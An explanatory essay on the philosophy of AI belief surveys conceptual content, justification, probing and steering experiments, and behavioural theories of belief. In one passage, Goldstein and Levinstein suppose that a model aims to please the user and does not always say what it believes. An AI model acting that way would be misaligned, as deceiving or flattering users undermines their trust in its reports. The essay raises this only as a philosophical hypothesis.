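# Whether AI Systems Have Conceptually Structured Beliefs and Can Be Assessed for Justification

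## What it means to have concepts, beliefs and justification

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue text. A multimodal model also takes in images or sound. If a user gives one a photograph of a heron in a pond and asks what the picture shows, it will typically answer with something like "A grey heron is standing in shallow water." People then say, as they would of a person, that the model recognised the heron, believes there is a heron in the water, and had good grounds for its answer. Whether these claims are literally true depends on what concepts, beliefs and justification are, and philosophers were arguing about all three long before language models existed. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of these disputes, Millière and Buckner (2026) point out that researchers often leave their assumptions about such terms unstated, which helps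 explain why informed people can reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

The heron sentence raises three separate questions. Does it express concepts, so that the model has some grasp of what a heron is, or has the model merely produced the word in a suitable place? Does it express a belief, that is, does the model take it to be true that a heron is in the water? Could that belief be justified? Answering yes to one question doesn't settle the next. A birdwatcher can have the concept of a heron and wonder whether a distant grey shape is one without yet believing it, and people often believe things for bad reasons. But if the contents of beliefs consist of concepts, as many philosophers think, then a system without concepts has no beliefs, and so none that could be justified.

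### Conceptual and nonconceptual content

The content of a mental state is how it represents the world. Suppose someone believes that her car is in the driveway. A physicist could describe the same situation in terms of particles, but that description would misreport her belief because she doesn't use those concepts to think about her car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) uses a similar example to introduce the conceptual constraint, the rule that a description of what someone thinks or says should use only concepts that person has.

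Two ideas support the rule. The first is that a description of a person's state should be faithful to how she apprehends the world, and the second is that this depends on the concepts she has. Defenders of nonconceptual content accept the first idea but deny that apprehension always depends on concepts. Content is conceptual if a subject can represent it only by having the concepts needed to state it, and nonconceptual if a subject's state can have it even when the subject lacks those concepts.

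The encyclopedia entry treats concepts themselves as abstract components of contents, and the mastery of a concept as a psychological achievement. To ask whether a model has the concept of a heron is therefore to ask about mastery, and philosophers disagree about what mastery takes. (Gareth Evans, who introduced the notion of nonconceptual content in 1982, required that a thinker be able to recombine her concepts freely, a condition known as the generality constraint.)

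Nonconceptualists draw their examples from perception, animals and infants, and processing below the level of the person. In David Marr's theory of vision, states of the early visual system register "zero-crossings", roughly the places where brightness changes most sharply. Hardly anyone who can see has the concept of a zero-crossing, and a person's beliefs don't affect what these states register. Of these examples, this one is closest to the situation of someone studying a neural network. A researcher may find an internal state that tracks edges or feathers and label it accordingly, but the label uses the researcher's concepts, and the network need not have them.

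The most discussed argument for nonconceptual content is based on colour perception. A viewer can distinguish two very similar red chips, red27 and red29, although she has no concept more specific than *red* for either. Her experience therefore seems to represent a difference that she lacks the concepts for. John McDowell replies that she does have a fine-grained concept, which she can express as *that shade* while she looks at the chip. His critics answer that a real concept must still be usable after the sample is gone, and that people can distinguish far more shades than they can later recognise.

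Even if the critics are right, their conclusion is ambiguous, as the philosopher Richard Heck pointed out in 2000. It could mean that a subject can be in a perceptual state without having the concepts needed to specify its content, or that experience has a different kind of content from belief. The colour chips directly support only the first claim, which is about the state and not the content. Seeing and believing might still share one kind of content, such as a set of possible worlds (all the ways things could be that would make the state accurate), and differ only in which concepts they require the subject to have. One attraction of this position is that it allows a perceiver to believe exactly what she sees.

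Several philosophers think that the two claims cannot be separated. José Luis Bermúdez asks why beliefs should require concepts and perceptions should not, if both have the same kind of content. Saying that belief and perception have different functions in the mind leaves unexplained why only one function requires concepts, and a difference in content is the obvious explanation. Josefa Toribio argues more directly that a description of a state must be faithful to how its bearer apprehends the world. A creature without conceptual capacities does not apprehend the world through concepts, so she concludes that it would be a mistake to attribute conceptual content to its states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sides with Bermúdez and Toribio, although the distinction between the two claims still has defenders. Toribio's argument depends heavily on the demand for faithfulness, which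 philosophers such as Robert Stalnaker, who identify all content with sets of possible worlds, appear to reject.

The distinction affects what we can conclude from experiments on models. An experiment can show whether a model does the things that someone with the concept of a heron can do, which is evidence about the model's state. We need a further argument, like Bermúdez's or Toribio's, to conclude that the model's states have a different kind of content from human beliefs.

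### Belief

Philosophers use the word "belief" more broadly than most people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes it as the attitude of taking something to be true, which need not involve reflection or uncertainty. In this sense, people believe that they have heads. What a person believes is a proposition, roughly what a sentence expresses, so someone who accepts "snow is white" and someone who accepts "Schnee ist weiss" believe the same thing. Philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, along with hoping, doubting and fearing that a proposition is true. Someone who believes a claim is typically disposed to act as if it were true, and according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, philosophers and psychologists commonly take this role in producing action to be what beliefs have in common.

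None of this settles whether the attitude consists in having a certain item in the head, behaving in a certain pattern, or taking responsibility for a claim in conversation. But the definition does require more than uttering a sentence. An actor who announces on stage that the house is on fire says the sentence without having the attitude, and a model that outputs the heron sentence might be doing the same.

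### Justification

Turri, in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, describes two jurors who have paid close attention to the same trial and so have the same good evidence that the defendant, Mr Mansour, is guilty. Miss Knowit bases her belief that he is guilty on the evidence, while Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. Both have propositional justification, since each has good reason to believe that he is guilty. Only Miss Knowit has doxastic justification, because only she bases her belief on that reason. The connection between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it is called the basing relation.

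Basing a belief on good reasons may not be enough to make it justified. Turri adds another juror to the same trial, who reasons from all the right evidence but thinks it points to guilt only because of how she reads the tea leaves. He concludes that doxastic justification also depends on how well a person uses her reasons. Silva, by contrast, questions in *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?* whether a justified belief has to be based on a reason in this way at all. Most epistemologists keep some version of the requirement.

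The heron photograph provides good evidence for the model's answer, since it shows the bird's long neck and grey plumage. But the model may have answered on some other basis. Perhaps its training made "heron" the most likely word for any large bird in a pond. The answer would then be true and supported by the picture, but it would still resemble Miss Not's verdict more than Miss Knowit's.

Many philosophers think that only a conceptually structured state can serve as a reason. This view has roots in Wilfrid Sellars's attack on a bare sensory "given". McDowell argues that rational relations can hold only between states with conceptual content. Bill Brewer adds that a subject must appreciate her reason as a reason, and that someone whose perception has conceptual content already grasps how it bears on what she might believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on nonconceptual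 content, opponents reply that a nonconceptual state can still be consistent with a belief or make it more probable.

### How a model turns an image and a question into an answer

At the core of a model is an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. The connections between units have numerical strengths, the weights, and training adjusts the weights little by little so that the network makes smaller errors at some task. For a language model the task is to predict the next token. Tokens are the pieces of text that the model works with, either whole words or fragments: GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", as Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note. From the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

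P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

To generate text, the system picks a likely token, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again on the result.

The dominant design for such networks is the transformer. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates the vectors layer by layer. Its central operation, attention, lets each vector take up information from the other tokens in proportion to their relevance. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the vector for "it" take up information from "class". After training on trillions of words, the network continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. To make a conversational assistant, developers train it further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked.

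An image reaches the network in much the same form as text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which a separate network, the vision encoder, cuts the image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and uses the other vectors to refine each one. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. Averaging over neighbouring patches reduces the grid to 16 by 16, or 256 visual tokens, each covering 56 by 56 pixels. A learned linear projection then converts these tokens to the same width as the language model's own vectors. In the version of Gemma 3 studied in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), that width is 2,560 numbers, and visual and textual tokens pass together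 through 34 layers. Its successor, Gemma 4, can represent an image in more or less detail, with limits that range from 70 to 1,120 tokens (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026).

The language model now has a single stream of visual and textual tokens, from which it learns to predict only text. As the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains for models of this type, developers leave the visual tokens out of the error that training reduces, so the model never learns to output them. The picture enters as a grid of vectors that need not match any word in the vocabulary, but the output is always a string of words. The verbal form of the answer is therefore weak evidence about the internal states that produced it. A visual token might encode the bird's exact shade in a form quite unlike a concept, and the model would still answer "grey".

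### Where a model holds information

When people say that a model knows or believes something, the information in question could be in any of four places.

| Place | What it might hold in the heron example | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | That herons eat fish | Until someone retrains or edits the model |
| Context | The photograph, the question and the answer so far | As long as the system keeps supplying it to the model |
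| Activations | The vectors that the network computes from that photograph and question | While the model processes that context, or while the system keeps a cache |
| External memory | Entries in a database of birds that the model can search | Until someone changes the database |

*Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls what the weights hold "parametric memory" and the activations and caches that form as the model reads "contextual memory". These caches store the vectors that later tokens will need when they attend to earlier ones. They let a model use a fact from the current conversation without any change to its weights, a point central to *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026). *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead classes activations and caches as parametric memory along with the weights,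 because all of them are internal to the model. That grouping is too coarse for questions about belief, since the weights outlast a conversation and the activations usually do not.

The line between context and external memory is not sharp either. A system may look up a passage in a database and insert it into the context, and Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on which kind of memory the passage then belongs to.

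Human belief does not correspond neatly to these four places. A model's weights seem to be the natural counterpart to the many beliefs a person holds without currently thinking about them, but the information that there is a heron in this particular photograph never enters the weights. If the user then says that the bird is a plastic decoy, the model may change its answer for the rest of the conversation, but the change will disappear when the conversation ends unless the system saves it. A person who learned the same thing would probably still believe it next week.

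### Four views of whether models qualify

On the representational view, to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and plays the right part in inference and action, so finding out whether a model has beliefs means looking inside it. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines both internal representations and dispositions to act. Millière and Buckner read the paper as finding strong reasons to credit models with representations but weaker reasons to credit them with beliefs, since a model's answers can shift with the wording of a prompt. On the behavioural view, whether a system has beliefs depends on what it does and would do, whatever its internal make-up. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a strong position close to this view. They argue that people are justified in taking models to answer questions, and that nothing can answer a question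 without beliefs and intentions.

Robert Brandom sets a different standard for having concepts. On his account, a speaker who makes a claim takes on a commitment, which she must answer for. She may or may not also have an entitlement, which is the right to make the claim. She has the concepts in the claim if she has mastered its inferential role: what it follows from, what follows from it and what it rules out. Someone who claims that a heron is standing in the pond has to grant that a bird is standing in the pond, and has to withdraw the claim if she learns that the heron is a decoy. Sceptics hold that models have no beliefs or concepts at all. Some regard ascribing beliefs to a model as a category error that comes from anthropomorphism, while others allow it as a useful pretence.

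David Chalmers offers a way around part of this dispute in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Because people usually understand beliefs as mental states, anyone who ascribes beliefs to a machine seems to ascribe a mind to it. Chalmers suggests that researchers look instead for "generalized propositional attitudes", a broader class of states that don't imply a mind. Ascribing these states may be enough to explain what a system does, but it leaves open whether they involve concepts and whether they can be assessed for justification.

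The four views disagree about what would distinguish a conceptual output from a nonconceptual one. One proposed mark of a nonconceptual state is belief-independence, which means that the state persists even when the subject's beliefs contradict it, as a visual illusion does when the viewer knows it is an illusion. This test seems to presuppose that the subject has background beliefs, which are the other beliefs it draws on when it forms, uses or revises a given one. A model whose answers vary with the prompt may have no stable store of them. The views also lead to different demands on justification. Someone who locates belief in internal representations will want to know whether the neck and plumage in the photograph caused the model to produce the word "heron". A follower of Brandom will challenge the model's claim to see whether the model can defend it, accept what follows from it, and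 give it up when it should.

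## The view that beliefs are internal representations

Someone who sees rain, says "It's raining" and picks up an umbrella seems to speak and act because of a single internal state that represents the rain. On the representational view, a language model has a belief if an internal state similarly represents a claim as true and guides the model's outputs. "The model believes that the bird is a heron" is then a claim about the model's activations, which researchers can check.

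Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a practical reason for looking for beliefs in a model's internal representations. An economist can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by letting her choose which one will earn her a dollar if it happens. A model can't collect the dollar, and it isn't clear that it would want it. But researchers can read all of a model's activations, change any of them, and run the model again from exactly the same starting point, which nobody can do with a brain.

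Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a model could represent truth even if training only rewards it for predicting the next word. They think the common objection that it can't confuses what training rewards with how the trained network achieves it. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, and humans came to track the truth about many things. Similarly, Goldstein and Levinstein point out that some internal grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. These arguments only show that models could represent the world, so the case that they do also depends on what researchers have found inside them.

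### How a probe reads a model

The standard tool is a probe, a small separate program that takes some of a model's activations and predicts a property of the text that the model is processing. Suppose a researcher wants a probe for truth. She collects sentences that are clearly true or clearly false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", and runs each one through the model. At a layer of her choice she copies out the vector for the sentence's last token, x, and labels it true or false. She then adjusts a second vector, w, and a number, b, until the score

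s = w · x + b

is positive for as many of the true sentences as possible and negative for the false ones. The vector w marks out a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score depends on how far along that direction a sentence lies. If she wants a probability, she can convert the score with the formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Last, she tests the probe on sentences that she left out of the fitting.

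Suppose each activation has two numbers, rather than the thousands in a real model, and let w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5. A sentence with the activation (2, 1) scores 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82 that it is true. A sentence with the activation (0.5, 1.5) scores −1.25, which gives a probability of 0.22. The probe receives only the activation, not the sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the method to working out from a brain scan alone whether someone believes the claim she is considering.

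The best-known success of probing involves Othello-GPT, a small language model trained by Li and colleagues. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses it as an example of a model that keeps track of a changing situation. In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so a single move can alter much of the board. Li and colleagues trained the model on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to output legal moves, even in a quarter of the game tree that they had excluded from training. Their linear probes, which used the kind of formula given above, recovered the state of the board poorly, but more complex probes recovered it with an error rate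 as low as 1.7%.

This result left room for doubt. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine that the activations only preserve the list of moves, and that a powerful enough probe has learned the rules of Othello during its own training and computes the board from that list. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a similar worry about climate models. A suitably trained classifier could identify jet streams in one, even though none of the model's variables represents a jet stream.

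Nanda and colleagues removed much of this doubt in 2023 by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. With these labels, linear probes could read the state of every square almost perfectly. A linear probe does little more than compute a weighted sum of activations, so the network itself must have done most of the computation needed to track the board. Both teams also edited the activations to change the model's record of a disc, and the model then produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. The probe's own computation cannot explain this change in the model's moves. Yuan and Søgaard reported in 2025 that larger and more recent models form very similar board representations.

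Even so, Beckmann and Queloz report that the model seemed to rely less on its representation of the board in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because simpler shortcuts were good enough by then. They also warn that Othello is a closed world with 64 squares and perfect information, so success there doesn't guarantee that a model can track the world at large.

### Representing things and facts

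Othello-GPT's states carry information about the board and affect what the model outputs. These are two of the five conditions that Goldstein and Levinstein collect from philosophical theories of representation, and they argue that models meet all five. A third condition is that the states must combine in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. As evidence that models meet it, they cite a network that Nanda and colleagues trained to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. At first the network memorised its training sums and did badly on new ones. After 10,000 passes through the data it did well on new sums too, and the researchers found that it now mapped the numbers onto a circle and did the addition there.

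The fourth condition is that relations among the states mirror relations among the things they represent. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, which had only processed text, a few examples pairing words for reds with numerical colour codes. It could then match words for blues with their codes, which suggests that its colour terms already stood in something like the right relations to each other. Finally, some philosophers require that the states got their function from a selection process, as perception did from evolution. Goldstein and Levinstein think that training is such a process, since it keeps the weights that reduce error.

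The argument's main attraction is that it doesn't depend on any one theory of representation being correct. But the evidence comes from quite different systems and doesn't show that any single state of a general-purpose assistant meets all five conditions.

Beckmann and Queloz sort much the same research by three kinds of understanding. In conceptual understanding, a model connects the many ways one thing can appear. In state-of-the-world understanding, it connects things as they are connected in fact. In principled understanding, it replaces memorised facts with a compact rule, as the addition network did.

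Their main example of conceptual understanding comes from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the model's activations as combinations of a few directions, called features, drawn from a very large set. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input was its name, a description, a sentence in another language or a photograph, and its strongest responses were all to inputs about the bridge. The researchers then set this feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model normally answered that it had none, but with the feature raised it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

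Beckmann and Queloz take this feature to be a functional counterpart of a human concept, because a single state responds to very different presentations of the bridge and affects what the model says. They add that the feature can be wrong. If training gave it the function of representing the bridge, then its activation for something else is an error. This matters because many philosophers think that a real concept must have correct and incorrect uses. The feature is good evidence that the model can recognise the bridge under many descriptions, but much weaker evidence of belief, because a feature for the bridge does not by itself represent a claim about the bridge that could be true or false.

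A model's representations of facts come closer to being beliefs. According to Beckmann and Queloz, certain layers contain weights that link one feature to others, so that activity in the bridge feature also activates a feature for being in San Francisco. Experiments that intervene on these layers indicate that a model adds such information mainly there. However, such a link might record only what people tend to say about the bridge. To have beliefs, a model would have to represent claims and treat some of them as true and others as false.

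### Four conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as a belief. All four come in degrees.

The first is accuracy. A probe's readings should be mostly right about matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs, because otherwise beliefs would not help explain the model's success. When the readings are probabilities, researchers can grade them with the Brier score, which assigns an estimate p a penalty of (1 − p)² if the sentence is true and p² if it is false. A probe that gives "Paris is the capital of France" a probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.01, but if it also gives 0.9 to "Paris is not the capital of France", it gets a penalty of 0.81 for that sentence.

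Something like this happened to probes that Azaria and Mitchell built in 2023. They had reported high accuracy, but their sentences contained no negations. In an earlier study, Herrmann and Levinstein negated sentences from a set of common facts, and accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. This happened even when they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. Many properties coincide with truth in a set of well-known facts, such as being easy to confirm online, and a probe can pick up any of them.

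Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, since a model might have good grounds for a false belief. They decided against it because reasonableness is much harder to test. A state can therefore meet their standard for belief whether or not it is justified.

Coherence requires the readings to fit together. For any sentence A, they should roughly obey the rule

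P(A) + P(not A) = 1.

The probe that gave 0.9 to both sentences about Paris fails because its readings add up to 1.8. A coherent probe should also give the same reading when a sentence is rephrased, and it should work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Burns and colleagues built a method around coherence in 2022. Its advantage is that nobody needs to know which sentences are true. The number of stars in the Milky Way may be odd or even, for example, but a coherent believer won't be confident of both. However, a probe can easily be coherent without reading what the model believes about the real world. A probe that tracked what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories could give 0.95 to "Holmes lives in Baker Street" and 0.05 to its negation, and could be just as consistent about everything else in the stories.

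Uniformity means that the same decoding method should work for every subject. Suppose the best direction for reading truth is (1, 0) for statements about cities and (−1, 0) for statements about plants. The cosine between these directions is −1 (it would be 1 if they were the same), so a probe fitted to cities would classify true statements about plants as false. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against uniformity. Of the four conditions, this one seems the least essential to belief. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic and allow that a model that tracked truth in a piecemeal way would still have beliefs in some sense, though those beliefs would be much harder to read.

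The last condition is use, which requires the model to rely on the state in producing its output. Suppose the activation (2, 1) comes from the sentence "Umbrellas help keep people dry". A researcher subtracts w from it, giving (0.5, 2), and the probe's estimate drops from 0.82 to 0.15. The researcher then asks the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the state meets the condition. If it still recommends the umbrella, the probe has detected something that doesn't affect this answer.

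Marks and Tegmark tried a simple version of this test by altering a supposed truth direction and checking whether a model became worse at labelling statements true or false. A general test is much harder to design because true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker. Researchers therefore can't predict how changing a belief should affect a model's output unless they also know what the model is trying to do.

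### From decoding to use

The truth probes of 2022 and 2023 are now mainly of historical interest, since they were fragile and were used on models that are now old. Their failures showed that researchers need to intervene on a state as well as read it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did both on a large scale in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. The title refers to a theory in neuroscience on which information becomes available for report and reasoning when the brain broadcasts it to many processes at once. The researchers asked whether some of a model's internal states play a similar role.

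Their method, the Jacobian lens, looks for states that dispose a model to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Let h(ℓ, t) be the vector for token t at layer ℓ. The researchers calculated how a small change to this vector would alter the final-layer vectors at the same position and at every later one, t′. They then averaged the results over many positions and a thousand prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t.

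Averaging removes effects that are specific to one prompt. Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ) and converting the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary produces a ranked list of words that the activation inclines the model to say. Each word has its own direction. The researchers define an activation's J-space component as the part that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can reconstruct. This component never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

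They then changed this component to see how the model's answers would change. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 prompts with a similar unstated intermediate step, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

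"Spider" may simply have carried some of the answer "8" with it. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier, measured by depth in the network, so the model apparently used the idea of a spider before it worked out the number of legs.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested how much of the information a probe reads is used by the model. For each of 90 prompts, they made a probe for the hidden step without using the lens, then split it into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside it. Swapping the part inside changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the part outside. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed. Most of what the probe could read therefore had little effect on the answer except through the J-space.

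The same state can also matter for one task and not for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages that never named the language they were written in, and swapped the model's directions for two languages, such as "Spanish" and "French". The model then identified a Spanish passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. Across eight passages, the lens recovered the name of the language about equally often in all the tasks. Being able to decode a state during a task therefore does not show that the model uses it for that task, even if the model uses it for others.

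Another experiment bears more directly on whether these states are concepts. Someone who has the concept of France can use it in many different thoughts, and the researchers tested whether the model could use a single direction as flexibly. They swapped the direction for "France" with the one for "China" as the model processed prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap produced the right answer for China in each case. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap worked 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may do its arithmetic outside the J-space, or the lens may miss the states that the model uses for numbers. The lens is also limited to single tokens, and many concepts take several to express.

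### From use to belief

A state can guide what a model does without being a belief. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about an old painting, and partway through the sentence "orange" was the top word in the lens readout. The model seemed to be representing oranges, but there was no claim about oranges for it to accept or reject. In another test, they asked it to add a rhyming line to "The soldier marched into the night". The lens showed "fight" before the model wrote the line, which ended in "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the representation of "fight" with one of "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead. This state controlled the choice of words, but it was more like a plan than a belief.

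So a list of words that the model is using isn't enough to show what it believes. "Spider" might appear in the list because the model takes the animal to be a spider, or because it is only considering the possibility. The older truth probes were designed to detect whether a model accepts a claim, but they gave little evidence that the model used what they detected. Combining the two methods would make a much stronger case for belief. Researchers would need to find a state that coherently marks many different claims as true and that changes the model's later inferences when they reverse it.

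Even that might not satisfy Goldstein and Levinstein, who think that nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act. They do not think it matters that most models only produce text, because a person whose life took place entirely in text could still have beliefs. They also reject the objection that text alone cannot connect a model's words to the world. They worry most about models' sensitivity to the wording of a prompt. If an internal state guides behaviour under one wording but not another, it is hard to call it a belief. They find some encouraging evidence in how models play economic games, but conclude that it does not settle the matter. Their examples come from GPT-3 and GPT-4, so newer models may behave more consistently.

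Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways of answering the worry. One is to treat each conversation as a separate agent, whose beliefs and desires last as long as the conversation does. The other is to say that a model has stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its answers vary because it does not always say what it believes. But if inconsistent answers can always be explained as lies, they no longer count against the claim that a model has beliefs, and the case for that claim has to rest entirely on evidence from inside the model.

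Treating conversations separately fits better with another of Goldstein and Levinstein's replies. The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that a person believes something only if she is able to give it up when faced with strong evidence against it. A user cannot change a model's weights by talking to it, but the model's activations respond to new evidence during a conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that, even if Helton is right, a model could have beliefs in the form of activations while its weights held only unchanging representations. It could then believe that there is a heron in the photograph, while the information in its weights that herons eat fish would not by itself count as a belief.

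## The view that beliefs are patterns in behaviour

On the behavioural view, a friend's belief that it is raining is a matter of things like moving the picnic indoors and being ready to warn people about the wet steps. A language model's activations would then matter to whether it believes something only because they produce its behaviour.

### Superficialism and belief*

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone with a certain pattern of tendencies, such as seeking out company and talking to strangers. Something in extraverts' brains presumably explains these tendencies, but a person with the same tendencies and a different brain would be just as extraverted. Schwitzgebel holds that belief works the same way, and he calls his position superficialism because it makes belief depend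 entirely on fairly easily observed facts and not on the underlying architecture.

Schwitzgebel's main argument uses an alien whose internal workings are as different from ours as possible. The alien recoils at an advertisement for plaid dungarees, would never buy a pair, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. Most of us would say it believes plaid dungarees are hideous. We would not say this of a creature with a brain like ours that had none of these tendencies. Schwitzgebel adds that we care about people's beliefs because we want to know what they would do, feel and infer. If two friends reacted to dungarees in the same way but had different kinds of brain, we would still want a word for what they had in common.

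These cases count against any theory that requires a humanlike brain, but the representational view doesn't require one. Its defenders can say that the alien has some internal state that represents dungarees as hideous, however strange its biology. The two views do differ on whether a system has beliefs if it behaves like a believer but no such state guides its behaviour. Schwitzgebel's extreme example is a solid balsa wood object that always acts as a believer would. He doubts that such an object is physically possible, but on a purely behavioural theory it would have beliefs.

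Schwitzgebel's own theory is not purely behavioural. He includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as a feeling of revulsion at the sight of dungarees, and he thinks that something with no experiences at all could be at best a borderline believer. Since people are unlikely to agree soon about whether any machine is conscious, he proposes a second concept, belief*, which leaves consciousness out. A model has the belief* that herons eat fish if it meets roughly these conditions:

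- It consistently says so when someone asks.
- It often says so when the fact bears on something else that it is writing.
- It rarely denies it, claims not to know, or denies something that plainly follows from it.
- It combines it with its other beliefs* to reach conclusions that matter to what it is about to say.
- These dispositions stay fairly stable unless the model receives new evidence against the claim.

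In March 2025 Schwitzgebel judged that models generally fell short of this standard. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron and then, in the same reply, cobalt. He thought models probably did have beliefs* about common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an old model, so its mistakes are weak evidence about current ones, but the conditions still apply. They are deliberately vague, like the conditions for being an extravert.

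Schwitzgebel expects the asterisk to disappear in practice. Suppose a robot in a nursing home stores some pills in a drawer and someone secretly moves them. At pill time the robot goes to the drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anybody has moved the pills. It would be natural to say the robot believed they were still there. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, introduces the term "quasi-belief" for a similar purpose. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it really has a belief.

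### From answering questions to having beliefs

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that models have beliefs in the full sense. They start from what they regard as a plain observation, that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They then argue that having some mental features implies having others. On their account, anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about that topic, and anything that knows something also believes it. Answering is also an action, and actions involve intentions and goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent.

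They treat behaviour as evidence of belief, whereas a behaviourist claims that belief consists in behaviour. Finding Jones with a knife over a corpse is evidence that he is the murderer, and the mere possibility that he is innocent doesn't weaken that evidence. For the same reason, they are not troubled by thought experiments about systems that behave just like people but have no minds. These cases show only that behaviour could mislead us, which was already known. A sceptic has to identify something that those systems lack and then show that language models lack it too.

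Someone might accept that Claude answered a question about the capital of Spain and still deny that it knew the answer. Cappelen and Dever reply that we infer what people know from their answers all the time, as teachers do when they set exams. They add that if Claude didn't know any geography, its long run of correct answers would look like a fluke. This second point is weaker than the first, because a sceptic can explain the correct answers by the model's training, and whether that training gave it knowledge is the question in dispute.

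Their argument depends most on the opening observation. They defend it by claiming that people detect minds with a success rate well above 99%. The obvious counterexample is ELIZA, an early chatbot that produced canned replies by simple rules, but it didn't fool people for long. In the best-known case, a company vice-president who thought he was typing to a person lost patience after four of its sentences.

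However, the high success rate comes mostly from easy cases, such as telling people from refrigerators. Until recently, almost everything that could hold a long and sensible conversation was human, so nobody could check whether we were detecting minds or only fluent speech. Cappelen and Dever consider a version of this worry and point out that we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very unfamiliar bodies. This suggests that we don't rely on human appearance. But most of these creatures talk like people, so the examples don't show that we can tell a mind from fluent speech.

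### When talk of beliefs earns its place

According to interpretationism, a related theory that Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson developed, a system has beliefs and desires if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies this theory to cases in which a model uses a new name to refer to something new. Attributing beliefs and intentions to the model explains these cases more easily than describing the details of its computations does. For an interpretationist, this is direct evidence that the model has beliefs and intentions.

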